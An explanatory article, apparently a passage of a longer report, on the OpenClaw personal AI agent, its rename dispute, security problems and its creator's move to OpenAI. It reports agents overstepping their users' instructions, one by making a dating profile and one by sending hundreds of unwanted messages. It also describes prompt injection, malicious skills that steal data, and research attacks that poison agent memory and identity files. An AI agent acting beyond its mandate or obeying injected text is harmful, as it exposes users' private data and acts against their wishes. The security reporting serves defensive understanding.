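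The most important outside contribution was Pi, Mario Zechner's coding agent. Ronacher (2026), in *Pi*, describes it as the small agent "under the hood of OpenClaw". Pi communicates with the LLM and runs the tools, while OpenClaw connects it to chat apps and keeps track of conversations. Ronacher had used Pi to build his own Telegram bot, and Zechner had built a similar agent called mom. Neither project became famous, so OpenClaw probably didn't succeed because of its basic technology. But Ronacher also says that Steinberger had got him and Zechner hooked on agents in the first place.

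Steinberger told Orosz that OpenClaw mostly moves text around and that nothing in it is really difficult, but the hard part was making it simple to start and hiding the technology behind a chat. He worked a lot on an installer that needs only one line of text, checks for missing software and guides the user through choosing a model. He thinks OpenClaw beat the many startups working on agents because they took themselves too seriously, while he wanted it to be fun and weird.

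He passed all the sponsorship money on to the projects whose code OpenClaw used, except Slack, which he thought was big enough to do without it.

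## January 2026: the name dispute, the hijacked accounts and the security warnings

Steinberger settled on "Clawdbot" after getting the web address clawd.bot, which he loved for being short and catchy. He didn't expect the project to become so big. In a podcast released on 24 January, three days before he had to give up the name, he said he had looked it up: "There's no trademark for this." The quotation appears in Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic 'forced' him to rename the viral AI agent*, a digest of a Business Insider article.

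He was right about the exact word, since Gleanmark's *ANTHROPIC, PBC*, a list of the company's American trademarks, has no entry for "Clawd". It does list "Claude", which Anthropic applied for in February 2023 and registered for AI services in January 2025. Anthropic also registered "Claude" for downloadable software, which is what OpenClaw is, on 23 December 2025, less than two weeks before "Clawdbot" appeared at the top of the project's GitHub page.

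### Why Anthropic objected

"Clawd" and "Claude" sound the same in American English. In Secure Your Trademark's *Anthropic Forces “Clawdbot” to Rebrand as “Moltbot”*, the trademark lawyer Xavier Morales explains that the sound matters more than the spelling. The legal test is whether people who come across the two names separately might think one company is behind both. An American trademark board found SEYCOS too close to Seiko for watches, for example. Confusion was especially likely here because many people ran Clawdbot on Claude. Morales adds that owners who let such names pass may find it harder to defend their trademark later. He sells trademark searches, so it suits him to conclude that Steinberger should have paid for one, but his explanation of Anthropic's interest is convincing.

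Anthropic's *Trademark guidelines* forbid any use of its names that implies a connection with the company. Anthropic also had a crab mascot called Claw'd, which Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, considers the inspiration for Steinberger's choice of the name Clawdbot. According to a second digest, Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic was 'really nice' in renaming email*, Anthropic owns the Clawd trademark. That can't refer to a US registration, though a company can also gain some rights in a name by using it.

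Anthropic has since gone further against another company, suing the AI security firm Abnormal over a logo. It told Axios that the lawsuit was about protecting its trademarks, not going after Abnormal's business (*Anthropic sues AI security firm Abnormal over logo*, 2026). Anthropic probably would have objected to "Clawdbot" whoever had made it.

### Two emails and a new name

Steinberger told Fridman that the first email, from an Anthropic employee, was a very friendly request to change the name fast. He asked for two days to find a name that was available as a web address, on Twitter, on GitHub and on several services that distribute software. He then got a second friendly email saying that the lawyers were getting uneasy. On 27 January, after two nights without sleep, he chose "Moltbot", mainly because he had a set of addresses for it.

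In his announcement of the final name, Steinberger describes the choice of "Moltbot" more cheerfully, as the result of a "chaotic 5am Discord brainstorm" with the project's users. The name refers to the way lobsters moult, or shed their shells, to grow. Dropping the "d" to make "Clawbot" would have been easier, but he wrote on Twitter that he was "not allowed to".

Steinberger's descriptions of Anthropic's behaviour vary. On Twitter he wrote that it had forced him to change the name and that it "wasn't my decision". In the second Business Insider digest, he called the company "really nice" for sending someone internal instead of its lawyers. In his announcement, he wrote that the legal team had asked politely, and added "Fair enough." Drew, in *Why OpenClaw FKA Clawdbot Matters*, describes "legal threats". These accounts are compatible, since even a polite email about uneasy lawyers would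 have left him little choice.

Other developers were angrier. On 9 January Anthropic had blocked outside tools from posing as Claude Code, and David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, had called the company's recent moves "customer hostile". Some saw the name dispute as another such move, since Clawdbot made Claude more useful and didn't compete with it.

### The hijacked accounts

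Cryptocurrency promoters had already been bothering Steinberger, creating coins named after his project and urging him to claim a share of the trading fees, which would presumably have looked like an endorsement. Someone posted about coins in the project's Discord chat about every half hour, although the rules forbade it, and his Twitter notifications became unusable. He calls it the worst online harassment he has experienced. He didn't need the money and replied publicly that he would never issue a coin, as The Hans India's *Clawdbot Rebrands as Moltbot After Anthropic Trademark Dispute* reported.

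When Steinberger changed the project's name on Twitter, he had a second account ready to take the old name, but someone else claimed it in the roughly five seconds he needed to move his mouse to the other window. The old name was soon being used to promote new coins and spread malware. On GitHub, he renamed his personal account by mistake, and somebody took that name in the half minute or so before he noticed. He then lost a package name on npm, a service for downloading JavaScript code, because he had reserved the account but not the package.

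The new owners could reach people who trusted the old names and had no reason to expect a change. Steinberger blames the services for offering no protection against this. His criticism is reasonable, since a site could easily hold a released name for a few days. Friends at Twitter and GitHub helped him recover the accounts. This took GitHub's staff a few hours, partly because of faults in their own system, and Twitter's staff about a day.

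Steinberger says he was close to crying and to deleting the project. He remembers thinking, "I did show you the future, you build it." He kept it because other people had put time into it and had plans for it.

Morales thinks Steinberger lost "incalculable brand equity" through the change, but the GitHub figures show no sign of this. Clawdbot had just over 60,000 stars when it was renamed, and it gained about 13,000 a day over the next three days, twice the daily average for the following two weeks. The press coverage of the dispute probably helped. Shares in Cloudflare, whose network some users relied on to reach their agents, rose 14 per cent on the day of the change, and Fortune (2026) reported that people credited Steinberger's project for the rise.

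### OpenClaw, in secret

Steinberger never liked "Moltbot". After sleeping on it again, he thought of "OpenClaw", and this time he called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to ask whether the name was all right. He didn't think OpenAI could claim the word "open", but he wanted to be sure. He also had trademark searches done.

Steinberger planned the second name change carefully and tried to keep the new name secret. A few contributors helped him list every name they had to secure. He invented decoy names and kept checking Twitter for any mention of the new one. He also paid $10,000 for a business account to claim a Twitter name unused since 2016. Codex took about ten hours to rename everything inside the program, and Steinberger spent another ten planning.

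He announced the name on 30 January, and almost everything worked, except that a copy of the project's website spread malware. His agreement with Anthropic required him to hand over the old web addresses and didn't let him redirect visitors to the new one, so people following old links would get an error page and might then find a fake site through a search. (In Fridman's transcript he says he was barred from using "OpenClaw.AI", but that is the project's actual address, so he must have meant an older one.) His best criticism of how Anthropic handled the matter is that it didn't allow redirects. A redirect for a few months, with a notice that the project and Anthropic were unconnected, would have protected users without doing much harm to the trademark.

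The first name change was over a trademark, and the second happened because Steinberger disliked the new name. Roytburg, however, attributes the changes largely to "politics".

### Moltbook

Between the two changes, on 28 January, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* implies the date. Moltbook looked like the discussion site Reddit, but the agents were supposed to post while people watched. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre, they posted and commented every few hours on subjects from automation tricks to consciousness. One agent described how it could now wake its user's phone, open any app and type.

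Moltbook's name and timing made it easy to mistake for Steinberger's work. People wrote to him in capital letters, begging him to shut it down, which he couldn't do. He said OpenClaw had made the site much easier to create, but that anyone could have built it and filled it using other agents.

Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at Tesla, called the agents' social network "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Agents Are Autonomously Building Their Own Social Network*. Steinberger called it art and "the finest slop", a common word for worthless AI-made content, and stayed up an extra hour to read it. He thinks the posts were so varied because OpenClaw's users had given their agents different personalities.

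The most alarming posts are poor evidence of what agents would write on their own. Fridman believes people prompted agents to write many of them so they could share the screenshots, and Steinberger agrees that nobody can tell how much the agents wrote unprompted. A Wired reporter also got onto the site, which was supposed to exclude humans.

Moltbook was also insecure. 404 Media reported on 1 February that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent's account. Steinberger asked what the worst outcome could be, apart from a stranger posting slop in an agent's name. Fridman replied that agents might reveal the keys to paid services. Steinberger's answer also leaves out the risk that agents on Moltbook were reading text from strangers while many could run commands on their owners' computers.

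### Why a personal agent is risky

A personal agent has wide access and also has to read text written by other people, such as emails and web pages. An LLM receives this text together with its user's instructions and cannot always tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the text so that the agent mistakes them for its user's. A successful attack on a chatbot that is only summarising a web page might produce a false summary, but if the model can also read the user's email and send messages, the attacker may be able to steal private information.

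This can happen even when each permission is reasonable on its own. Reading web pages and looking up appointments are each harmless enough, but an agent that does both can carry information from one to the other. In Fortune (2026), a researcher named Shea-Blymyer gives the example of an agent that opens a restaurant's booking page while it has access to a calendar full of personal details. He says the "fundamental tension" in such systems is that more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous.

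Agents can also do unwanted things without being attacked. In February the news agency AFP reported on Jack Luo, a computer science student who had set up his agent to explore what it could do and to join sites for agents. He later discovered that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible matches. Luo said the profile didn't represent him properly. His instructions had been broad, and the agent had enough access to interpret them loosely and act on that interpretation.

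### Skills from strangers

Skills, the folders of instructions that teach OpenClaw new tasks, add another risk because users can download them from ClawHub, a public directory. The research paper *VeriGrey* (2026) points out that anyone with a GitHub account could upload one. An agent could also install skills by itself. A skill may include programs as well as instructions, so installing a bad one can be like running a stranger's software.

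In January a hacker used a harmless demonstration to show how easily this could go wrong, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. Cisco's AI security team then tested a third-party skill and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge and used prompt injection on the agent. The team also criticised the directory for not checking submissions properly.

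Criminals were doing the same on a larger scale. Koi Security documented the campaign under the name ClawHavoc, as *ASTELD* (2026) describes in a case study of OpenClaw. Reports in early February put the number of malicious skills at more than 400, though the exact count is less certain than the campaign's existence.

Steinberger responded by arranging for VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files for malware, to scan every skill with AI. He said this wouldn't be perfect but would catch a lot. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills, including two that stole information from Macs. Scanning is difficult because skills are partly written in ordinary English, and an instruction to read a file and send it somewhere may be what one user wants but a way to steal from another.

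### Who should use it?

Shadow, the contributor who had added Discord and was now a maintainer, warned that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for anyone who didn't understand how to run a command line. When newcomers on Discord asked Steinberger what a terminal was, he told them they shouldn't use OpenClaw yet. In an email to CNBC, which TechTarget quotes, he called it a "hobby project" that needed careful configuration and wasn't meant for non-technical users.

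He says they didn't listen and installed it anyway. But his own one-line installer made this very easy, because people could start the program without reading the warning in the documentation.

*ASTELD* summarises similar warnings from large companies. Microsoft told people not to connect OpenClaw to their main work or personal accounts and to run it in a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer that limits the damage. Trend Micro, a security company, wanted businesses to protect OpenClaw as carefully as their most important servers. Some of these firms sell security products, but their advice was sensible and close to Steinberger's own. He said in January that the project was "all vibe-coded" and that he didn't know whether any company would touch it.

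### What researchers measured

Academic researchers soon began testing OpenClaw systematically. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (February 2026) gave the agent realistic personal tasks and planted fake secrets to see whether they would leak. The paper found critical weaknesses at several stages of the agent's work. The effects of an attack could also build up over a long conversation, which a test with a single question and answer would miss.

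For *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), researchers from UC Santa Cruz and five other institutions and companies ran 12 attack scenarios on a live copy of OpenClaw with each of four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The attacks corrupted what OpenClaw keeps between conversations, which the researchers divide into capabilities (roughly, its skills), identity (its soul file) and knowledge (its memory). Attacks on all three had consistently high success rates.

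OpenClaw reuses these files, so a single attack may influence conversations days later, when the user has forgotten the email or web page that caused it. The researchers conclude that the weakness comes from how such agents work and isn't specific to one model. Twelve scenarios are too few to estimate how often ordinary users are harmed, but enough to show that choosing a leading model doesn't solve the problem.

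A broader study, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), tested six agents of this kind, combined with several models, on 205 cases. The cases fell into 13 categories, from gathering information about a target to stealing data and disrupting a business. The aim was to find out how far a problem could spread once a model had tools, as well as whether it would refuse a dangerous request.

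### Steinberger's replies

At first the security reports annoyed Steinberger. Many were about the danger of exposing OpenClaw's control page to the internet. He had warned users in the documentation never to do this, but the settings allowed it, so researchers counted it as a vulnerability. He told Fridman it took him a while to accept "that's how the game works".

He also thought that some critics were exaggerating for attention. He argued that OpenClaw was not much riskier than a coding agent running without permission prompts, which was how every good engineer he knew worked. The risk was much smaller, he said, if only its owner could message it and it stayed on a private network. Those precautions reduce the risk of attacks through the chat or the network, but they don't help when the agent opens a malicious email its owner has asked it to read.

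Steinberger admitted that nobody in the industry had solved prompt injection. He recommended strong models because weak ones are "very gullible", even though he loved the idea of running everything on a user's own computer. He cited his public Discord agent as evidence. People tried to trick it into revealing its soul file, which he kept secret, and he says it laughed at them. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an attacker who succeeded might not have told him.

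Steinberger acted on the reports. The release of 30 January included 34 security-related changes, and OpenClaw gained a command that checks a user's settings for common mistakes. He wished more researchers would send a fix along with their complaint. One did early on, and Steinberger "basically hired him". Steinberger told Fridman that security would be his next focus.

### Restrictions in China

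In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw on office computers at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, but did not ban it nationally. Their concerns included leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and high energy use. The Chinese technology companies Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on OpenClaw, several local governments offered measures to build an industry around it, and investors spoke of a "lobster trade".

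Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was internally testing a desktop program based on it.

### Version 2.0 and the audit

OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026, with faster installation, a redesigned interface and sessions that several people could share. The Register, a technology news site, criticised its security. According to ClawBeat's digest of the review, *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), the program had a new store for passwords and keys but didn't encrypt them on the disk, so anyone who obtained a copy of the file could read them. It also had a sandbox for untrusted code, but users had to switch it on.

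The Register's reviewer concluded that the release made OpenClaw easier to install without making it secure by default. Default settings matter more as the audience grows, because the people Shadow had warned away in January are the least likely to change them. The rival NanoClaw runs its agents in isolated containers from the start. This makes the agents less convenient, because they can't use files and programs outside their containers unless somebody gives them access.

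Version 2.0 included fixes from an outside audit. The security company Trail of Bits examined OpenClaw as part of an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, using Codex for some of the search and human experts to review the results. It confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity, 16 medium and six low, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own announcement. None was critical, and the developers fixed all those that needed action.

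Several of the faults involved losing track of permissions during a task with many steps. Suppose a user lets a colleague give instructions to an agent and withdraws that permission an hour later. An agent that checked the permission only at the start would carry on with the colleague's task. Unlike prompt injection, this kind of fault has a definite fix, which is to check the permission again before each action.

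The audit didn't find everything, or didn't cover every add-on. On 26 September, five days after ClawBeat's summary, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed a high-severity flaw in the add-on that connects OpenClaw to Slack. The add-on didn't check whether someone had permission for what they asked it to do.

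## The February 2026 blog post and the choice of OpenAI

In early February 2026, while researchers were still finding security flaws in OpenClaw, Steinberger had to decide whether to carry on alone, start a company with investors' money or take a job at a large AI company. He discussed these options with Fridman less than a week before he joined OpenAI. By then he was choosing between OpenAI and Meta, and he said that nothing was final.

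A few weeks earlier, he hadn't considered working at either company. He told Fridman that the choice was as hard as some of his past breakups, and that he would love the two companies to merge.

### Carrying on alone

Steinberger roughly estimated that OpenClaw was costing him between $10,000 and $20,000 a month. Gizmodo (2026) reported that range and concluded that "something had to give". Roytburg gives a lower figure, up to $10,000, and attributes it to the server, though Steinberger didn't break down his estimate.

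The losses probably didn't force him to join OpenAI. Even a loss of $20,000 a month is only $240,000 a year, and he says he never needs to work again. Part of the loss was voluntary, since he was giving all the sponsorship money to other projects. He called the loss "fine" and expected to reduce it. OpenAI was already helping a little with free tokens.

Steinberger doubted that OpenClaw could ever support itself on donations. He cited Tailwind, a popular toolkit for designing web pages. By his account, coding agents now use Tailwind on people's behalf, so nobody visits its website any more, and it earns so little that it had to cut 75 per cent of its employees.

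### Starting a company

Steinberger said every big venture capital firm was in his inbox, asking for 15 minutes of his time. Fridman suggested Steinberger could raise hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Steinberger agreed that he could raise a lot, but neither mentioned an actual offer.

He had been a chief executive before, had burned out, and didn't find the idea exciting. He also feared a conflict of interest. For example, a volunteer might send a pull request that adds an audit log, a record of who did what and when. Large companies will pay for this feature. Steinberger would then have to either give away something his company could sell or deny users of the free version a useful feature for the sake of his profits.

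Steinberger could have switched to a licence that restricts commercial use, but he thought this would be very difficult with so many contributors. It may have been legally easier than he suggested, since the MIT licence lets a company put contributed code in a product with stricter terms. But contributors might well have felt cheated, and he liked OpenClaw being free without conditions.

### Zuckerberg and Altman

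Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, contacted Steinberger on WhatsApp and asked when they could have a call. Steinberger replied that he didn't like calendar entries and suggested talking straight away. Zuckerberg asked for ten minutes to finish coding, which impressed Steinberger. They then argued for about ten minutes over whether Claude Code or Codex was better. Steinberger says Zuckerberg later called him eccentric but brilliant.

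Zuckerberg and a colleague spent most of a week trying out OpenClaw and telling Steinberger what was great and what was "shit". The colleague, who appears in the transcript as "Ned", was probably Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub who had joined Meta. Steinberger took their interest as a big compliment and said he hadn't had the same from OpenAI.

OpenAI's technology attracted Steinberger. A confidentiality agreement kept him from giving details, but he told Fridman to think about what OpenAI's deal with Cerebras, which makes chips that run AI models very fast, would mean for speed. He compared the offer to being handed Thor's hammer.

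Faster agents would have changed Steinberger's working day. When tasks took 20 minutes each, he needed seven or eight agents to stay busy. If they took two minutes, he would need only one or two and could stop switching between so many problems. The tenfold increase is hypothetical, since he didn't give the real number.

Steinberger described Altman as thoughtful and brilliant, based on "the little time I had". In the transcript, he also says that he knows "no people at OpenAI", which is a little odd, because he had called Altman in January to ask about the name OpenClaw. Either he meant that he knew nobody there well or the transcriber misheard him.

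Anthropic doesn't seem to have been a serious option. Steinberger wrote on X that it had only sent "love letters from their legal department", according to OMR's *OpenAI vs. Meta, Anthropic & Europe*. He had described the same emails more kindly in January.

### What the companies offered

Meta, OpenAI and Steinberger have not published the terms of either offer. Heath (2026), in *How did Meta lose the ClawFather?*, cites unnamed sources who said Meta offered more money but Steinberger preferred OpenAI's vision and general feel. Heath gives no amounts. The claim is plausible, because Meta was competing hard for AI staff and Steinberger could afford to take the lower offer, but it remains unconfirmed.

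Roytburg writes that OpenAI's offer was "likely" six figures or more, but this is a guess and covers any amount from $100,000 up. Commenters on Hacker News mentioned "a few million", also without evidence.

### Chrome and Chromium

Steinberger's condition for both companies was that OpenClaw stay open source. He had recently been to ClawCon, a user gathering in San Francisco with more than 1,000 participants, according to Vindobona's *From Vienna to Silicon Valley* (2026). People there told him they hadn't seen such excitement since the early days of the internet. He wanted OpenClaw to remain a place where people could experiment and learn, and thought it was too important to give to one company.

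Steinberger suggested that it might work like Chrome and Chromium. Chromium is an open-source web browser whose code anyone may build on. Google builds Chrome from it by adding its own branding, automatic updates and services such as synchronised bookmarks. Microsoft's Edge and several smaller browsers also come from Chromium. So does PDFium, the code that PSPDFKit adapted for its own products, so Steinberger's old company had benefited from this arrangement.

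Under this model, OpenClaw would be the equivalent of Chromium. Programmers could keep installing and changing it as they liked, while Meta or OpenAI built a simpler and safer product for everyone else.

The comparison also shows a weakness, because Google pays most of Chromium's developers and so largely decides the project's direction. When Google changed the rules for browser extensions in a way that weakened some ad blockers, the makers of other Chromium browsers had to accept the change or maintain the old code themselves. They had the right to maintain it, but this took time and staff that small companies may not have.

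Meta or OpenAI would have given up little by accepting Steinberger's condition. Under the MIT licence, either company could have built a product from the public code without hiring him. The licence also prevented anyone from withdrawing that code, so the condition mattered for future versions.

### The argument of the post

Steinberger announced his decision on 14 February in *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future*, a post of fewer than 500 words on his website, steipete.me. He had spent the previous week in San Francisco talking to the major AI companies, which had shown him unreleased research.

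He begins his argument with a new goal, "to build an agent that even my mum can use", which is an admission that OpenClaw wasn't one. When he installed it for his friend in Austria, he had to set up everything himself, including an add-on that runs Linux programs on Windows. The friend enjoyed using OpenClaw but could hardly have set it up alone.

Steinberger wrote in the post that an agent for his mum would need a "much broader change", more thought about safety and access to the newest models and research. There is good reason to think more about safety. Mijares Torres reports that one user gave an agent access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service, and it sent hundreds of unwanted messages. She also mentions the "lethal trifecta", one researcher's term for when an agent has private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world.

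An attacker needs all three to steal information, but a useful assistant needs them too. To answer an invitation, it has to read an email from someone else, check a private calendar and send a reply.

Joining an AI company could help with this, because the company can train its models to resist hidden instructions, while Steinberger could only choose among finished models. But he could have done some of the work, such as making OpenClaw's default settings stricter, without a new job.

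His argument about the newest models is also only partly convincing. As an independent developer, he could use any company's models once they were released. At OpenAI he would see new models earlier, but only OpenAI's. The job did give him far more computing power. Cawley reported in October that Steinberger claimed to have used $10 million worth of tokens in a month, at least 500 times what he was losing on OpenClaw each month in February.

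He then explains that he didn't turn OpenClaw into a company, though he could "totally see" it becoming a huge one, because he had already spent 13 years building one and considers himself a builder at heart. The 13-year figure is doubtful, but that doesn't affect his reasoning, which agrees with what he said in interviews. It is a good reason to turn down the investors, but it doesn't explain why he chose OpenAI over Meta.

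He gives two reasons for choosing OpenAI: it was the fastest way to bring agents to everyone, and he and its staff shared a vision. The first depends on how one measures speed. OMR puts Meta's apps at more than 3.5 billion daily users, while ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users. Meta also owned WhatsApp, for which he had written the first version of OpenClaw. If he only wanted to reach as many people as possible, Meta was the obvious choice.

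OpenAI's advantage was probably its models. Steinberger already did most of his programming with Codex and called himself its biggest unpaid advertiser. An agent that makes fewer mistakes is more useful to his mum than one that comes in an app she already has. This is a sensible argument for OpenAI, but the post doesn't spell it out.

### Reasons, promises and hopes

The post mixes statements of different kinds, and it would be unfair to hold Steinberger to all of them in the same way.

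| What the post says | Kind | Who has to make it happen |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't want to build another large company | Reason | Nobody |
| OpenAI is the fastest way to bring agents to everyone | Reason, based on a prediction | OpenAI |
| OpenClaw will move to a foundation | Promise | Steinberger |
| OpenClaw will stay open and independent | Promise | The foundation and its sponsors |
| He will be able to spend time on OpenClaw | OpenAI's promise, as he reports it | OpenAI |
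| OpenClaw will support more models and companies | Hope | The maintainers and the model companies |
| Even his mum will be able to use an agent | Hope | Steinberger and OpenAI |

Openness is the easiest promise to check, because anyone can read the licence. Independence is harder to check, because Steinberger doesn't say what he means by it. A foundation could be formally independent while OpenAI paid all its bills and employed its main developers.

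The foundation didn't exist yet when Steinberger published the post. He wrote that he was "working on making it a foundation", so readers had to trust him to set it up properly while he started a demanding new job. He called OpenAI's commitments "strong" but didn't say what they were, whether OpenAI had put them in writing or how much of his week they covered.

He had also told Fridman that OpenClaw wasn't something he would work on until he was 80. He had many other ideas, and in the short term he planned to get through a backlog of perhaps 3,000 pull requests.

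### What the post leaves out

Steinberger doesn't mention pay in the post. He had told Fridman that he wasn't doing this for the money, though he also said it would be gratifying to "put a price on all the work I did for free".

He also says nothing about who would control the foundation. What "independent" meant in practice would depend on who chose its board, who owned the OpenClaw name and web addresses, who could approve changes to the code, and how long OpenAI kept paying.

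He doesn't argue against Meta either. He thanks everyone he talked to that week but names no company other than OpenAI. A few weeks later, Heath had lunch with him at OpenAI's offices for Steinberger's first interview since joining. Heath writes that Steinberger didn't address why he had picked OpenAI over Meta. He may have been polite, and the confidentiality agreement may also have covered details that would have made his reasons clearer.

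The post does not indicate that anyone else might be joining OpenAI with him. Shortly before the announcement, The Information reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks to hire Steinberger and "a handful of other people" who helped maintain OpenClaw. Its sources, two people directly involved in the talks, also said the two sides were discussing a foundation.

### Hiring a person or buying a project

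OpenAI hired Steinberger. Neither his post nor Altman's announcement indicates that it bought OpenClaw, although many people described the deal that way. Vindobona writes that Altman was "buying" the hottest project in AI along with Steinberger's expertise. Reuters' *OpenClaw founder Steinberger joins OpenAI, open-source bot becomes foundation* (2026) distinguishes his hiring from OpenClaw's move to a foundation in both its headline and its text.

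A company that buys a software business normally gets its code, name, customers and staff. OpenClaw had no paying customers, and its code was free to everyone. Parts of the code belonged to the people who had written them, since contributors to a project like this usually keep the rights to their work. Willison counted 600 contributors, so buying all those rights would have been a lot of trouble for very little gain.

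Hacker News users argued about this in a long thread started by mfiguiere. Aurornis pointed out that the post only says Steinberger is joining OpenAI. Others called it an "acquihire", which normally means buying a small company mainly to hire its employees. Strictly speaking, that is wrong too, because there doesn't seem to have been a company to buy.

The people who used the word had a point, however. Steinberger had written or directed most of OpenClaw's development, so whoever employed him would have considerable influence over the project without owning any of it. If OpenAI also hired several other maintainers, as The Information expected, it would have even more.

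A commenter called keepamovin, who makes a product named BrowserBox, saw the hire as a way to get a competitor cheaply. The commenter argued that a large company should approach a popular project early, before revenue, investors and good lawyers raise the price. Some companies may behave this way, but the argument depends on the developer not knowing what the project is worth, and Steinberger had already sold control of one company and was turning down dozens of investors.

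### Altman's announcement

Altman confirmed the news on X on Sunday 15 February. The post *OpenAI hires the "I ship code I don't read" guy* reproduces his full statement. He called Steinberger a "genius with a lot of amazing ideas" about how very smart agents will work with one another, and said Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents". He added, "We expect this will quickly become core to our product offerings."

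It isn't completely clear what Altman means by "this". The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents* takes it to mean Steinberger's work at the company. That is the natural reading, because Altman only turns to OpenClaw in his next paragraph, where he says that a foundation will house it, that its code will stay open and that OpenAI will keep supporting it.

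Altman confirmed the foundation, the open code and some kind of support, but he didn't use the word "independent". Steinberger used it in his own message on X, which Tech.eu's *Austrian creator of viral OpenClaw joins OpenAI* (2026) quotes: "OpenClaw is becoming a foundation: open, independent and just getting started."

Altman also left out Steinberger's hope that OpenClaw would support more models and companies, and he didn't repeat the promise that Steinberger could spend time on it. Short announcements leave out many things, so these omissions don't prove that the two disagreed. But only Steinberger had publicly promised independence, and OpenAI could fulfill everything in Altman's statement by making a small annual donation.

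Steinberger wrote about changing the world and helping his mum, while Altman wrote about OpenAI's products. A popular personal agent from OpenAI could satisfy both men. They would find it harder to agree if an improvement to OpenClaw made it a better alternative to ChatGPT.

### First reactions

Most commentators discussed what OpenAI stood to gain. Gizmodo saw the hire as an effort by OpenAI to win back its "mojo", since programmers had come to think of Claude as the tool for serious work and ChatGPT as the one for chatting. Vindobona cites the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, which described the hire as welcome publicity at a time when well-known developers were leaving OpenAI and investors wanted to see profits.

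On Hacker News, the user lumost suggested a financial motive. OpenAI planned to earn money from advertising in ChatGPT, but people who use OpenClaw read their answers in WhatsApp or another chat app, and may use several companies' models. If millions of people switched to agents like this, they would never see the adverts. Hiring Steinberger could help OpenAI build an agent that those people would prefer, although they could still use OpenClaw for free.

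Another user, TSiege, argued that OpenAI could easily have built something similar but didn't want to be liable for the harm it might do. A separate foundation would keep some distance between OpenAI and OpenClaw's accidents. This is speculation, though the problems with malicious skills help explain why a large company might want that distance.

TSiege also thought the hire made OpenAI's concern about safety look like a pretence. Someone called nilkn pointed to the post's promise of "a lot more thought on how to do it safely" and replied that it was too early to say OpenAI had given up on safety. The reply is reasonable, because a company that hires the developer of an unsafe program may want him to make a safer one, and OpenAI hadn't said it would sell OpenClaw as it was.

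### Had he sold out?

Steinberger expected this criticism. He told Fridman that as soon as he announced a decision, people would say "he sold out". He answered that the project would continue and might have more resources than before. If the job didn't work out, he could always do his own thing again.

The accusation that Steinberger sold out to the highest bidder looks weak, since he was already rich and, according to Heath's sources, took the lower offer. But many critics were worried that he was going to work for one of a few very large AI companies that OpenClaw had challenged. As Roytburg explains, OpenClaw challenged them by letting people keep their assistant and its memory on their own computers.

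The Hacker News user sathish316 wrote that Steinberger had "let down the community". He thought OpenClaw was valuable because it took risks that no established company could take, and he expected it to end up serving OpenAI's business customers. Steinberger's post partly addressed this concern. It said that OpenClaw would still be there for programmers who like to experiment and for anyone who wants control of their own data, and that the safer product for ordinary people would be separate.

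That separation is sensible, but it means his best new ideas could go into OpenAI's product. He had feared this kind of conflict when he considered starting a company. If he invented a better memory system in 2026, he would have to decide whether to put it in OpenClaw or ChatGPT, and OpenAI, as his employer, would have a view on that decision.

### A sponsor that is also a competitor

OpenClaw works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and its users can switch between them. EastSmith, a Hacker News user, thought this made the program as important as the models. Someone who likes OpenClaw can replace Claude with GPT in a few minutes and hardly notice the difference in the chat.

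This gives a model company a good reason to want influence over OpenClaw. Without removing competitors, it could make its own model the default for new users, fix bugs in its own connection first, or give OpenClaw's developers early notice of new features. Each step could look harmless, and some might even be helpful, but together they would lead people to choose that company's model.

Steinberger answers by citing the goal of "supporting even more models and companies". He could also point out that companies other than OpenAI could cause problems for OpenClaw's users. Anthropic had blocked his friend for using a Claude subscription with OpenClaw, while Steinberger said all the other companies had been helpful.

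The licence also offers some protection. If the foundation favoured OpenAI too openly, other developers could copy the code and continue without it. They would need people to maintain the copy, as with Chromium, and users would have to move. On Hacker News, ryanmcgarvey said moving would be difficult because he had so many scripts and memories in OpenClaw. blackoil replied that he had made them all in a few weeks and that other programs could reuse them. That is probably right, since OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files.

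The foundation could do without OpenAI's money more easily than without its staff. A dozen sponsors paying $20,000 a year each would cover the loss Steinberger described if it ran to $20,000 a month. That doesn't include salaries, and OpenAI was now paying Steinberger's, so an independent foundation would need its own developers.

### Leaving Europe

Several Europeans regretted the news. Tech.eu quotes an Austrian who was happy for Steinberger but wondered whether any European company had made him a counter-offer. A professor at a European university asked on X why Europe couldn't keep such people.

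Steinberger replied that most people in the United States were enthusiastic, while in Europe people insulted him and shouted about regulation and responsibility. This wording comes from *Steipete on why Europe can't retain talent* (2026), an English version of his reply, while Briefly's *OpenClaw creator says Europe's stifling regulations are why he's moving* uses the milder "scolded". He wrote that if he built a company in Europe, he would have to struggle with investment protection laws, employee rights and "paralyzing labor regulations". He said most people at OpenAI worked six or seven days a week and earned accordingly, and that this was illegal in Europe.

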